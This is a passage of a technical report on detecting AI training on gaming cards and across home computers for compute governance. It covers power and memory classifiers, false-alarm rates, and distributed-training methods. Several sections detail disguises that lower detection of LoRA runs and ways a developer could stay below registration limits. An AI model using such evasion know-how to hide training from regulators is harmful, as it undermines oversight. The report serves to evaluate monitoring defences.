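Each additional watt reported by the card therefore added about one watt at the wall. The rest of the computer draws most of the 76 watts. The agreement is good on average, but individual readings typically differed from the line by 38 watts. When the card reports 300 watts, the formula predicts 367 watts at the wall, and a reading anywhere from about 330 to 405 watts would be normal.

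A smart plug could therefore expose a crude forgery, such as a card that reports 50 watts while drawing 300. It would not confirm the small fluctuations that the classifier relies on, since changes in the processor's power use can easily hide them. It also can't check temperature, memory use or the other signals. A laptop's battery makes the comparison harder, because it can supply power when the plug doesn't and draw power when the card is idle.

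When Rahman and Tajdari included the 36 disguised runs in the fit, wall power rose by 1.5 watts for each watt the card reported, because some disguises made the computer's main processor work hard. NVML doesn't measure that processor. An outside meter can therefore provide extra evidence as well as a check on the card's readings, although some games and video editors also use the processor heavily.

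### Games and other untested work

The most important gap for consumer hardware is that the listed non-AI workloads include no games, although Rahman and Tajdari don't describe 14 miscellaneous runs, which might include some. The closest workload is rendering, partly in Blender, a 3D graphics program that uses some of the same hardware as a game. But a renderer works steadily through a fixed scene, while a game's load changes with what the player does. Games with features like DLSS also combine graphics with AI inference, which none of the listed workloads does.

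The number of different programs is also small. Rahman and Tajdari count 16 non-AI workloads in one place and 19 in another. Repeating a program many times gives a better idea of how the classifier handles that program, but says little about others. Suppose the classifier had been tested on 16 unfamiliar programs and labelled all of them correctly. If the programs were a random sample of what people run, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, would be

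1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%.

Lowering this limit to 1% would require testing about 300 programs without an error. The real programs weren't a random sample either, and 34 of the 185 non-AI runs were of an idle card, which is easy to distinguish from training.

A convincing test for home use would therefore need hundreds of games and other demanding programs, all kept out of the data used to build the detector. It would include long sessions, games with their AI features switched on and off, and normal computer use, with a video playing or a chat program open beside the game. Collecting this data wouldn't require new technology, because NVML already provides the readings. It may be harder to persuade enough people to share records of when and how they use their computers.

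The range of training programs also matters. Rahman and Tajdari name ResNet, GPT-2 and BERT, all small and fairly old models, among their ordinary training runs. They also recorded 42 undisguised LoRA runs but don't report a separate detection rate for them. LoRA is one of the most practical ways to train a language model on a gaming card, so an average detection rate over all training may not be a good guide to detecting training at home. Someone might also use software like LLMQ, whose constant traffic between the card and main memory could make training easier to recognise, or harder if the classifier has no examples of it.

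### Other manufacturers' chips

Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA hardware released since 2020. It is unclear how well the classifier would work on older cards that provide the same readings, including those without matrix units.

AMD, Intel and Apple chips would need at least new software to collect the readings, and probably a new classifier. Rahman and Tajdari recommend trying similar signals on other manufacturers' hardware, but some signals may not have a close equivalent. For example, on Apple's computers and many laptops with Intel or AMD graphics, the graphics processor shares memory with the rest of the system, so a rise in memory use could come from a web browser. The memory features would be less informative on these machines than on an NVIDIA card, where they describe only the card's work.

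Rahman's next project is also limited to NVIDIA cards. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on the research funding website Manifund, describes a plan to build a machine with six RTX 3090s, high-end gaming cards from 2020. Sensors outside the cards would record heat, sound and magnetic fields, so the results would not depend on readings that the owner's software could falsify. This would add an older generation of gaming card to the evidence, although six cards in an open frame with a thermal camera are still quite different from a family's computer.

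## Why small fine-tuning runs are harder to detect than frontier training

Someone training a language model at home will most likely adapt an existing one with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Such a run is short and lacks many of the features that distinguish training from inference. A frontier run, which produces a leading model, keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months, so even a power meter outside the building might detect it.

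### An hour on one card

Take a LoRA run on an 8-billion-parameter model with 10 million tokens, roughly 7 million words. LoRA needs about 4ND operations, which gives

4 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

An RTX 5090 running at 80 trillion FLOP a second, 38% of its theoretical peak, would finish this run in about 67 minutes. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the card's maximum power as 575 watts, so the run would use at most 0.64 kilowatt-hours. Three hours of a game that drew 300 watts would use more, 0.9 kilowatt-hours.

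| Training compute | FLOP | Time on this card |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 3.2 × 10^17 | 67 minutes |
| Approval required under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^22 | 4 years |
| Ban on further training of an existing model, same draft | 10^23 | 40 years |
| Reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order | 10^26 | 40,000 years |

The estimate of 4ND is slightly low because it leaves out attention. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, give a fuller count. If the forward pass costs L in the frozen layers, A in attention and M in the added matrices, the forward and backward passes together cost

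(L + A + M) + (L + 2A + 2M) = 2L + 3A + 3M.

The backward pass includes L only once because the program doesn't compute how the frozen layers should change. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the attention terms add about 10% to the example. If the program also recalculates activations to save memory, it needs another forward pass, and the run takes at least 100 minutes.

Wang and colleagues' energy measurements suggest that 0.64 kilowatt-hours is realistic. Fine-tuning with compressed weights on H200s used about 4.5 joules per trillion FLOP, plus a fixed amount for each update. At that rate, the arithmetic in the example would take 0.4 kilowatt-hours, and a gaming card is probably less efficient than an H200.

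Many home runs are slower than this. Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4060, a cheaper gaming card with 8 GB of memory. The fastest set-up processed 573,000 tokens in about 16 minutes, which is less than 4 trillion FLOP a second by the 4ND rule. Another set-up, with shorter texts and a different 16-bit number format, took almost 28 minutes to process the same number of tokens, and a detector for home computers would have to recognise runs at both speeds.

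### What LoRA takes away

The next table compares three ways to fine-tune the example model. Its figures are based on 20 million added parameters, about the total from using rank 8 in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The last column is for QLoRA, a variant that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each and keeps the added matrices in 16 bits.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
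|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters that change | 8 billion | 20 million | 20 million |
| Arithmetic, FLOP | 4.8 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^17 |
| Original weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Gradients, optimizer data and 32-bit copy | 112 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Shortest possible update | 0.12 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Size of the saved result | 16 GB | 40 MB | 40 MB |

Full fine-tuning with a standard optimizer needs 128 GB before activations, four times the memory of an RTX 5090. The owner would have to keep most of that data in main memory, and the traffic between main memory and the card might reveal the training. With LoRA, everything fits on the card. The total is roughly 25 GB, including about 9 GB of activations for one text of 2,048 tokens if the program recalculates attention. A chat with the same model would use as much memory at about 70,000 tokens, so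 memory use alone wouldn't distinguish LoRA training from chatting.

LoRA also makes the backward pass harder to recognise. In full fine-tuning, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, but in LoRA the two take about the same time. At the assumed speed, each lasts around 0.4 seconds for a 2,048-token text. A card that is only processing one such text after another, without training, has similar timing because it also repeats a forward pass around every 0.4 seconds.

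The optimizer update shrinks most of all. With a 32-bit copy of the parameters, an Adam update moves about 28 bytes per parameter, and the RTX 5090's memory moves 1.8 trillion bytes a second. Updating 8 billion parameters would take at least 0.12 seconds if they all fitted on the card, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for 20 million. If the program updates the model after every 16,384 tokens, or about every 6.6 seconds, the whole run has 610 updates. Together, they need only a fifth of a second to move their data.

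In practice, the pause around each update is longer. Gargiulo and Kulp averaged an H200's supply current over 20 milliseconds and found that it typically dropped by about 68% during a LoRA update. A pause of 0.3 milliseconds would barely change that average, so the chip must have drawn little current for most of the 20 milliseconds. The pause is probably longer because LoRA's added matrices are small and numerous (448 in this example), and the chip waits while the program prepares work on them.

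A fast probe can detect a pause of that length, but a monitor that reads NVML once a second would usually miss it. If each reading covered a tenth of a second, the monitor would catch roughly one update in ten, and each would appear as a slightly low value among thousands of others. Some memory-saving methods even fine-tune without a backward pass.

### Power recordings of LoRA

LoRA removes the parts of the pattern calculated above, but it still keeps the card under heavy load. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs on four models of data-centre card, taking about ten power readings a second. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA had broadly similar power distributions. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also took similar times per step, even though LoRA needs about a third less arithmetic. QLoRA was considerably slower and used more energy, and its power draw changed less sharply.

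The similar power levels help a detector that has mostly learned from full fine-tuning, but power also depends on many other things. When Wang and colleagues increased the model size, the batch size or the length of the texts, power rose until the card approached its limit, and after that the work took longer. A detector that uses only power level therefore can't distinguish a LoRA run that reaches the limit from any other job that does.

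The clearest slow pattern in the recordings came from saving the model. Computation largely stopped during each save, and power fell close to that of a nearly idle card with a program loaded. The pauses were longest with full fine-tuning, shorter with LoRA and shortest with QLoRA, presumably because there was less to save. By default, the test program saved after every four updates, far more often than most people would. Someone fine-tuning at home might save only once, at the end.

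The L40S is the closest of the four card models to a gaming card. It belongs to the same generation as the RTX 4090 and has no NVLink. Recordings from the L40S and the older A100 were less regular than those from the H100 and H200. Wang and colleagues used four cards in each run of their main collection and didn't build a detector, so it isn't clear how much the irregularity would affect detection on a single card at home.

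### Ordinary LoRA is usually recognised

Despite all this, existing detectors seem to recognise LoRA fairly well when nobody tries to hide it.

The best evidence comes from Gargiulo and Kulp, who made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one H200. They recorded each of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, ten times in each of four modes: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. The other 250 recordings were of non-AI work. The classifier's 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models was measured across all 930 recordings.

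In a separate test, with every model represented in its training data, the classifier detected 94–100% of ordinary training (95% confidence interval, based on the differences between models). A third of the training recordings were LoRA, so even if the true rate were 94% and every miss were a LoRA recording, the classifier would have detected 82% of LoRA.

Rahman and Tajdari report a perfect score for undisguised runs, and 42 of their runs were ordinary LoRA. This suggests that one reading a second can also be enough to detect LoRA. The classifier probably recognised these runs from slower patterns, such as steady high power and stable memory, because readings a second apart could hardly have captured the updates.

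Neither result shows how well detection would work at home. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings all contain a complete update. But if updates came every 6.6 seconds, as in the example, about a quarter of five-second recordings would contain no update. No published study appears to give a detection rate for LoRA on a consumer card.

Some readings may also be missing. Avinash could read the RTX 4060's utilization and memory use, but NVML returned no power values, which he attributes to driver limitations. Rahman and Tajdari describe power draw as available on every NVIDIA card since 2016. One faulty or unsupported set-up doesn't disprove their claim, but a detector used on home computers would need to work despite such gaps.

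### When someone disguises the training

Detection rates fall when the operator tries to make training look like inference. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings with four disguises, one of which used LoRA. They tested classifiers that had learned from different sets of examples:

| Training to detect | Learned from ordinary work only | Also learned from the other three disguises | Learned from all four disguises, on other models |
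|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three disguises without LoRA | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Disguised LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Disguised LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The middle column of results is the most relevant to a new disguise. A classifier trained on three disguises detected almost every recording of the fourth, unless the fourth was LoRA. The last column suggests that unfamiliar models are less of a problem than unfamiliar disguises.

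The added rule looks for the update directly. The original classifier summarises a whole five-second recording, so one brief pause hardly affects its features. The rule instead finds the deepest dip in the current and checks whether the remaining signal consists mostly of slow fluctuations, as it does during an update. This raised detection of disguised LoRA to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp had set the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others. They also developed the rule after finding that LoRA was the weak point, so a fair test would need a disguise designed with the rule in mind.

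Rahman and Tajdari tested many more disguises with much less detailed measurements. In each of five rounds, they devised new disguises that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on the results. The new disguises often worked at first, and in the last round detection fell as low as 6% before retraining. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected all further runs of that kind.

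A regulator would want to know how the classifier does on a disguise it has never met. To estimate this, Rahman and Tajdari left out each of the 20 kinds in turn:

| Disguised training | Kinds of disguise | Average detection of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| On several cards | 4 | 99.6–100% |
| On one card | 14 | 93.8% |
| On one card, by someone who had studied the classifier | 1 | 87.4% |
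| The same, with LoRA | 1 | 42.6% |

The average detection rate for one card covers a wide range, from 59% to 100%. The classifier detected five kinds of training less than 90% of the time, and all five ran on a single card, where there is no data exchange between cards to reveal the training.

The 42.6% is an average over only three versions of the disguise, and it covers LoRA runs disguised by someone who knew how the classifier worked. The same designer hid full fine-tuning only about one time in eight, so LoRA probably accounts for much of the difference. Detectors missed most LoRA training in the hardest case that two researchers could construct, before the classifier had any examples, so the result does not show that they miss most LoRA training in general.

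Measuring power at the wall socket can still reveal disguises that keep the main processor busy. On the RTX 5080 desktop, these disguises raised the difference between wall power and the graphics card's reported power from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts.

Disguises also slow training down, which deters a large developer but is only a weak deterrent to someone with one card and a small dataset. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the four disguises reduced the number of training tokens per second by 28–69% compared with full fine-tuning. A company that lost 69% of its speed would need more than three times as many chips to finish a frontier run on schedule, and Rahman and Tajdari consider such costs unaffordable at that scale. A home user could leave the computer on overnight. If the memory allowed full fine-tuning of the example, it would take 100 minutes at the assumed speed, or about five and a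 half hours with the same 69% loss.

### Why large runs stand out

In a frontier run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power dropping by around 30% during each exchange. The paper proposes detecting the cycle with a single meter on the whole facility's power supply.

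A single card doesn't exchange data with other cards, so its power draw doesn't drop the way it does during that exchange. When Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100 during training, the repeating step changed its power draw by only a few watts, about 0.4% of the total.

The number of chips helps as well. If N chips each swing by an amount a at the same moment, the swings add up to Na. Random fluctuations of size σ that differ from chip to chip partly cancel and add up to only √N σ. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

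Na / (√N σ) = √N (a/σ).

When 10,000 chips run in sync, the pattern is 100 times clearer than on one chip with the same swing. Both effects make a frontier run easier to detect.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then looks for the path through these frequencies with the highest score:

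V = (1/n) max [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|].

Here n is the number of pieces, kⱼ is the frequency chosen in piece j, and L is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median. The second sum, weighted by λ, lowers the score for jumps between frequencies. Training produces a strong line that moves slowly, so it gets a high score. Inference for many users produces scattered fluctuations that no smooth path can follow for long.

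With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate in each five-minute window, the method detected at least 96% of simulated undisguised runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the rate in Rahman and Tajdari's study, detection fell to 33%.

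These results come from simulated data. The model of training power is based on published measurements of real facilities, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with measured power. The method also detects any regular rhythm, so other periodic work could trigger it.

Small runs appear in the simulation only as background. Each simulated facility runs four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together account for a tenth of its peak AI power. These jobs are present whether or not there is a large run, and Kimpson and colleagues included them when setting the alarm threshold, so a detector of this kind is meant to ignore fine-tuning.

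Large runs also last longer, which gives a detector more chances. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to disguise a large run, and only one, in its extreme forms, could hide most five-minute windows. The strongest form hid up to 73%. When they combined the evidence from successive windows, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole run, they caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

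If the windows had been independent, twelve of them, each with a 27% chance of detecting a run, would have caught about 98% of runs in the first hour. The actual figure is much lower, partly because the combined test is stricter and partly because the disguise worked better at some rhythms than at others, so a run that was hard to detect in one window tended to be hard to detect in the next. Monitoring for longer still improved detection, but the example fine-tuning run would be over after 67 minutes.

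In a small experiment, a model trained with the strongest disguise also needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. A developer of a frontier model would have to nearly double a very large compute bill and would still have an 87% chance of being caught within a day.

### Less signal and less importance

Rahman and Tajdari call the single-card case "much less important" than training on several cards. The recordings can't support that claim, because how much the single-card case matters depends on the purpose of a rule. The claim is also separate from whether small runs are harder to detect.

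The claim is clearly right for a limit on training compute. The example uses about 300 million times less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP, so failing to detect it would make no practical difference to a rule about frontier training. Failing to detect thousands of such runs would hardly matter either, unless they were parts of one larger run.

However, the compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, because fine-tuning starts from a model that someone else has already trained. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The fine-tuning run in the example adds less than a millionth of that. The owner of the gaming card still gets a model that benefits from all the earlier training and may behave quite differently from the original.

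Thinking Machines found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets, so it is a poor way to build a new leading model at home, though it works well for adapting an existing one. Most people who adapt models this way presumably have harmless aims, such as teaching a model to write in a certain style. Someone could use the same method to remove a model's safety training, and the power and memory readings might look identical.

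A detector that missed every LoRA run on a single card could still help enforce a limit of 10^23 FLOP, since one RTX 5090 would need 40 years to reach it. The same detector would be useless for enforcing a ban on fine-tuning models for dangerous purposes. Even a perfect detector would only narrow the search for violations of that ban, because it wouldn't reveal what a model had learned.

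## One model trained across many home computers

One RTX 5090 would need about 400 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training, but many cards could divide the work. At 80 trillion FLOP a second, a card does 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days. With perfect efficiency, reaching 10^24 FLOP in that time takes about 1,600 cards, and 10^26 takes about 160,000. Each card would do less than a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires approval, so the run would not exceed a limit applied to each computer separately.

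Electricity use wouldn't reveal much either. A card drawing its full 575 watts day and night uses 13.8 kilowatt-hours a day. That would raise an average American household's consumption by almost half, but charging an electric car can add as much.

The harder problem is communication. Computers that each hold a full copy of the model have to exchange gradients before every update, just as cards in one machine do. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 16 bits, one exchange is 16 GB. A home connection that uploads 20 Mbit/s needs

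(16 × 10^9 × 8) / (20 × 10^6) = 6,400 seconds,

or about 1.8 hours. The card could process 16,384 tokens for that update in ten seconds, so it would be idle more than 99% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a more extreme case. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, this way over 60 Mbit/s uploads would take about 5,000 years.

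### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges rarer. Each participant r starts from the shared parameters θ, trains alone for many steps and ends with its own version θᵣ. The R participants then exchange only the differences and update the shared model:

θ_new = θ − α(1/R) Σ(θ − θᵣ).

When α is 1, this is the average of all the versions. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo could run for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

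Later methods also make each exchange smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. Each took 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, so compared with sending everything in 32 bits, the data shrank by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

The software kept whatever it didn't send and added it to later exchanges. With the same compression, the upload in the 8-billion-parameter example would fall to about 220 MB and take 88 seconds. If the computers exchanged data every 30 steps, as in that run, each card would compute for five minutes, and then its computer would upload for about a minute and a half.

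Downloads are a separate problem. If 1,600 homes each fetched everyone else's update, each home would download 350 GB per exchange, so a network of that size needs some way to combine updates before homes download them. Even in the much smaller Covenant-72B run, the reported timing is hard to reconcile with the compression. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds per exchange for 20 participants limited to 500 Mbit/s, but downloading the other 19 updates at that speed should take about ten minutes.

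The model also gets worse when each computer trains alone for longer. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested training over typical consumer connections. Between two of its runs, the share of time spent computing rose from 74% to 85%, and the final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 22.7 to 28.2.

The loss also grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy of the model to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 copies means using six times as much compute for the same result. By that rule, n copies need n^0.195 times the compute. If each card held its own copy, reaching the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take about 9,600 cards instead of 1,600. This estimate is only a rough guide because it extrapolates very far from a measurement on eight copies.

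### Splitting the model between homes

A gaming card couldn't hold its own copy of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model of about 91 billion parameters for that much compute. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 1.5 TB of memory before activations, as much as 46 RTX 5090s have.

The alternative is to give each computer a few of the model's layers. The computers then pass activations forward and gradients back for every piece of text, so they communicate far more often than with DiLoCo. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives an example from Pluralis, a company that runs such projects. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model, the activations for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 MB at each handover, which takes about five seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. Pluralis changed the model's design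 so that these activations compress about a hundredfold, which cuts the handover to a twentieth of a second.

Larger models suit this method better. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of the handovers but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so the computers spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP (6ND) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
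| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Node0-7.5B (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer-grade cards |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time, each expected to have 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards, plus Pluralis's own machines |
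| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Home cards and rented cloud machines |

The largest run by compute, Covenant-72B, used eight B200s per participant rather than home computers. Eight B200s have the computing speed of about 18 H100s, so each participant would have had to declare its equipment under Scher and colleagues' draft, which sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s. The trained model was roughly as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

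Pluralis-8B was trained partly on consumer cards, but they seem to have done only a small part of the work. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors with mostly consumer cards took part for 40 days, and that the run produced 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a set of H100s in one place. But in mid-May the public dashboard showed that Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the computing power. The contributors' 8% was equal to about eleven RTX 5090s at peak speed. These figures come from one moment in a run that people kept joining and leaving. Home connections may be one reason the contributors' share was so small, since tests before the run led Avraham and colleagues to require 200 Mbit/s of bandwidth.

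Node0-7.5B is the clearest case of training on consumer graphics cards. The training run was small enough that one RTX 5090, running at 80 trillion FLOP per second, could have done the same computation in about eight months. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the larger Pluralis-13B as a systems test.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because few projects could assemble enough hardware. But it cites Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, as an encouraging precedent for volunteer projects. Folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second, enough for 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Ansari is more worried and warns that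 if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

### A study of deliberate evasion

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a well-funded developer could exceed the compute limits using only sites too small to require registration. Each site has at most the computing speed of 16 H100s and a 100 Mbit/s connection. The developer has up to two years, and the authorities are actively looking for the operation.

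Rahman built a simulator that multiplies the compute by several efficiency factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

The first two factors cover losses from infrequent exchanges (usually 2–10%) and from compression (usually about 1%). The factor η_rep covers the loss from averaging many separately trained copies. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and has the largest effect in most scenarios. The last factor applies only when sites split a model between them. A further adjustment lowers the result when limited memory forces the developer to train too small a model for too long.

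| Compute, after efficiency losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one well-planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit with hardware below every proposed registration limit. This is less alarming at the largest scale, where the developer spends $3.8 billion on a model that an efficient run could match with a fifth of the compute (last column).

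Several assumptions favour the developer, including unlimited training text and sites that always finish on time. The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times more copies. The conclusion for 10^24 FLOP is much more reliable, because a training run of that size needs only two sites.

The study is less informative about homes, because all its sites use data-centre chips and even the cheapest scenario puts about $800,000 of equipment at each one. Slow connections also raise the cost sharply. Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 Mbit/s, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. The 20 Mbit/s upload in the earlier example is in the part of that range where cost rises fastest. Gaming cards would also be severely short of memory. Nobody appears to have shown that a run of 10^24 FLOP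 on home computers is practical, even though 1,600 cards is not a large number.

### What each observer could see

| Observer | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Amount, timing and destination of a home's traffic | Encrypted contents, or what the card is doing |
| Coordinating server | Who takes part, when, and how much work they report | Whether the reports are true, unless it checks the work |
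| Driver on one computer | Kernels, memory use and power on that card | The other participants and the size of the run |

An internet provider would see the compressed 8-billion-parameter example upload less than 5 Mbit/s on average, or about 50 GB a day. That is a lot for most homes, but someone streaming live video around the clock could upload more. The timing might be more distinctive. Participants in INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter run, exchanged data about every 38 minutes. Many homes contacting the same addresses on the same schedule would be a better clue than any single home's traffic.

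In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) think that data volumes and addresses might reveal a training run split between cloud companies, but only if the companies shared information. Internet providers would also have to share information, because each sees only its own customers. Kryś and colleagues also expect that operators could mask the pattern. Rahman rates the effectiveness of monitoring by internet providers as "very low" and says more research is needed to establish whether any method works. No detection or false-positive rates seem to exist.

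The coordinating server is by far the best place to monitor a distributed training run. Pluralis's admission server checks each computer's hardware, connection and software, records an identity, and decides which layers the computer will handle. Another service regularly records which computers are present, and each computer reports its GPU use, bandwidth and completed work. An operator could use these records to add up the compute for the whole run, which a detector on a single card can't do. The reports come from machines the operator doesn't control, but the work itself can be checked. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator tested whether each participant's update improved the model, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text.

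The driver could show that a card is training, but some of the usual signs change. In Avraham and colleagues' system, the card runs the forward and backward passes and the CPU does the optimizer update, so the memory-heavy update that stood out on Gargiulo and Kulp's H200 never happens on the card. Instead, gradients move to main memory and new parameters come back, which NVML would record as traffic in both directions. Nobody appears to have tested a classifier on a computer taking part in a training run over the internet.

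Some participating computers do no training themselves. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 reinforcement-learning project, a network of computers generated answers that a smaller group of machines used to train the model. Epoch AI reports that generating the answers took four times as much compute as the training. A perfect training detector on a computer that generated answers would correctly report inference, even though the computer was helping to train a model.

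### Open projects and covert runs

All the runs in the table were public, so they can be found without a detector. Pluralis publishes a live dashboard with the number and location of participants, and Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a public blockchain. CrowdGPT, a smaller project, has a page called *Crowd-v1* where volunteers can download the untrained starting parameters of a 657-million-parameter model to train it together. A regulator could learn about such a project by reading its website or joining it.

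Open projects can still be hard to stop. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard et al., 2026) presents a method designed to keep training going when some machines fail, which would also help a run survive if enforcement removed some participants. Shutting down a central admission server would probably do more to stop a run than finding individual homes.

The main advantage of using home computers is that strangers can contribute, but a covert run can't openly invite them. Its organiser has to buy and place the machines or trust every owner to keep quiet. Rahman therefore considers whistleblower programmes highly effective against companies and other private groups, though not against governments. Rahman also recommends tracking chips and inspecting suspected sites at short notice. Finding one computer could expose others, since participants need some way to locate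 one another. With 1,600 homes involved, an informant or a purchase record seems more likely to reveal the run than a pattern in anyone's internet traffic.

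## False alarms and privacy when millions of machines are monitored

A monitor on home computers would check millions of machines whose owners never train anything, so even a small error rate would produce a lot of false alarms. In tests on nine card models, Rahman and Tajdari measured a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Suppose a detector with those rates gives one verdict on each of 10 million graphics cards:

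| Share of cards that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 989,000 | 275,000 | 78% |
| 1% | 98,900 | 303,000 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 9,890 | 306,000 | 3% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a card is training by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, 98.9/3.06, or about 32. If 1% of cards are training, the odds start at 1 to 99 and a flag raises them to about 1 to 3. If 0.1% are training, a flag raises them only to about 1 to 31. For half the flags to be correct in that case, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured.

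Nobody appears to have measured what share of gaming cards are training AI models at any one moment. SlashData, which surveys software developers, found that 9% of them were building and training AI models in early 2026, on any kind of hardware. Most people who own a gaming card aren't developers, and those who train models don't do it all day, so the share is probably well below 9%.

### Why waiting for more flags may not help

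A real monitor would classify each card far more than once. The error rates apply to 30-second windows, and a three-hour gaming session contains 360 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, that session would produce about 11 false flags.

The obvious remedy is to wait for several flags in a row before raising an alarm. If every window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false flag, three in a row would occur in about one in 100 three-hour sessions, and five in a row in about one in 100,000.

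But the windows in a session usually come from the same program on the same card, so a game that the classifier mistakes for training in one window will probably look much the same in later ones. In the extreme case, the classifier would mislabel 3.06% of sessions from start to finish and make no mistakes in the others, and waiting would remove none of the 303,000 false flags. In Kimpson's tests on an H200, one classifier came close to this by flagging every window in which a language model was processing prompts.

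Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two windows of a session, then n windows are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, the 360 windows are worth about ten. With a ρ of 0.5, they are worth two. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how their errors cluster, so nobody can yet calculate how much waiting would help.

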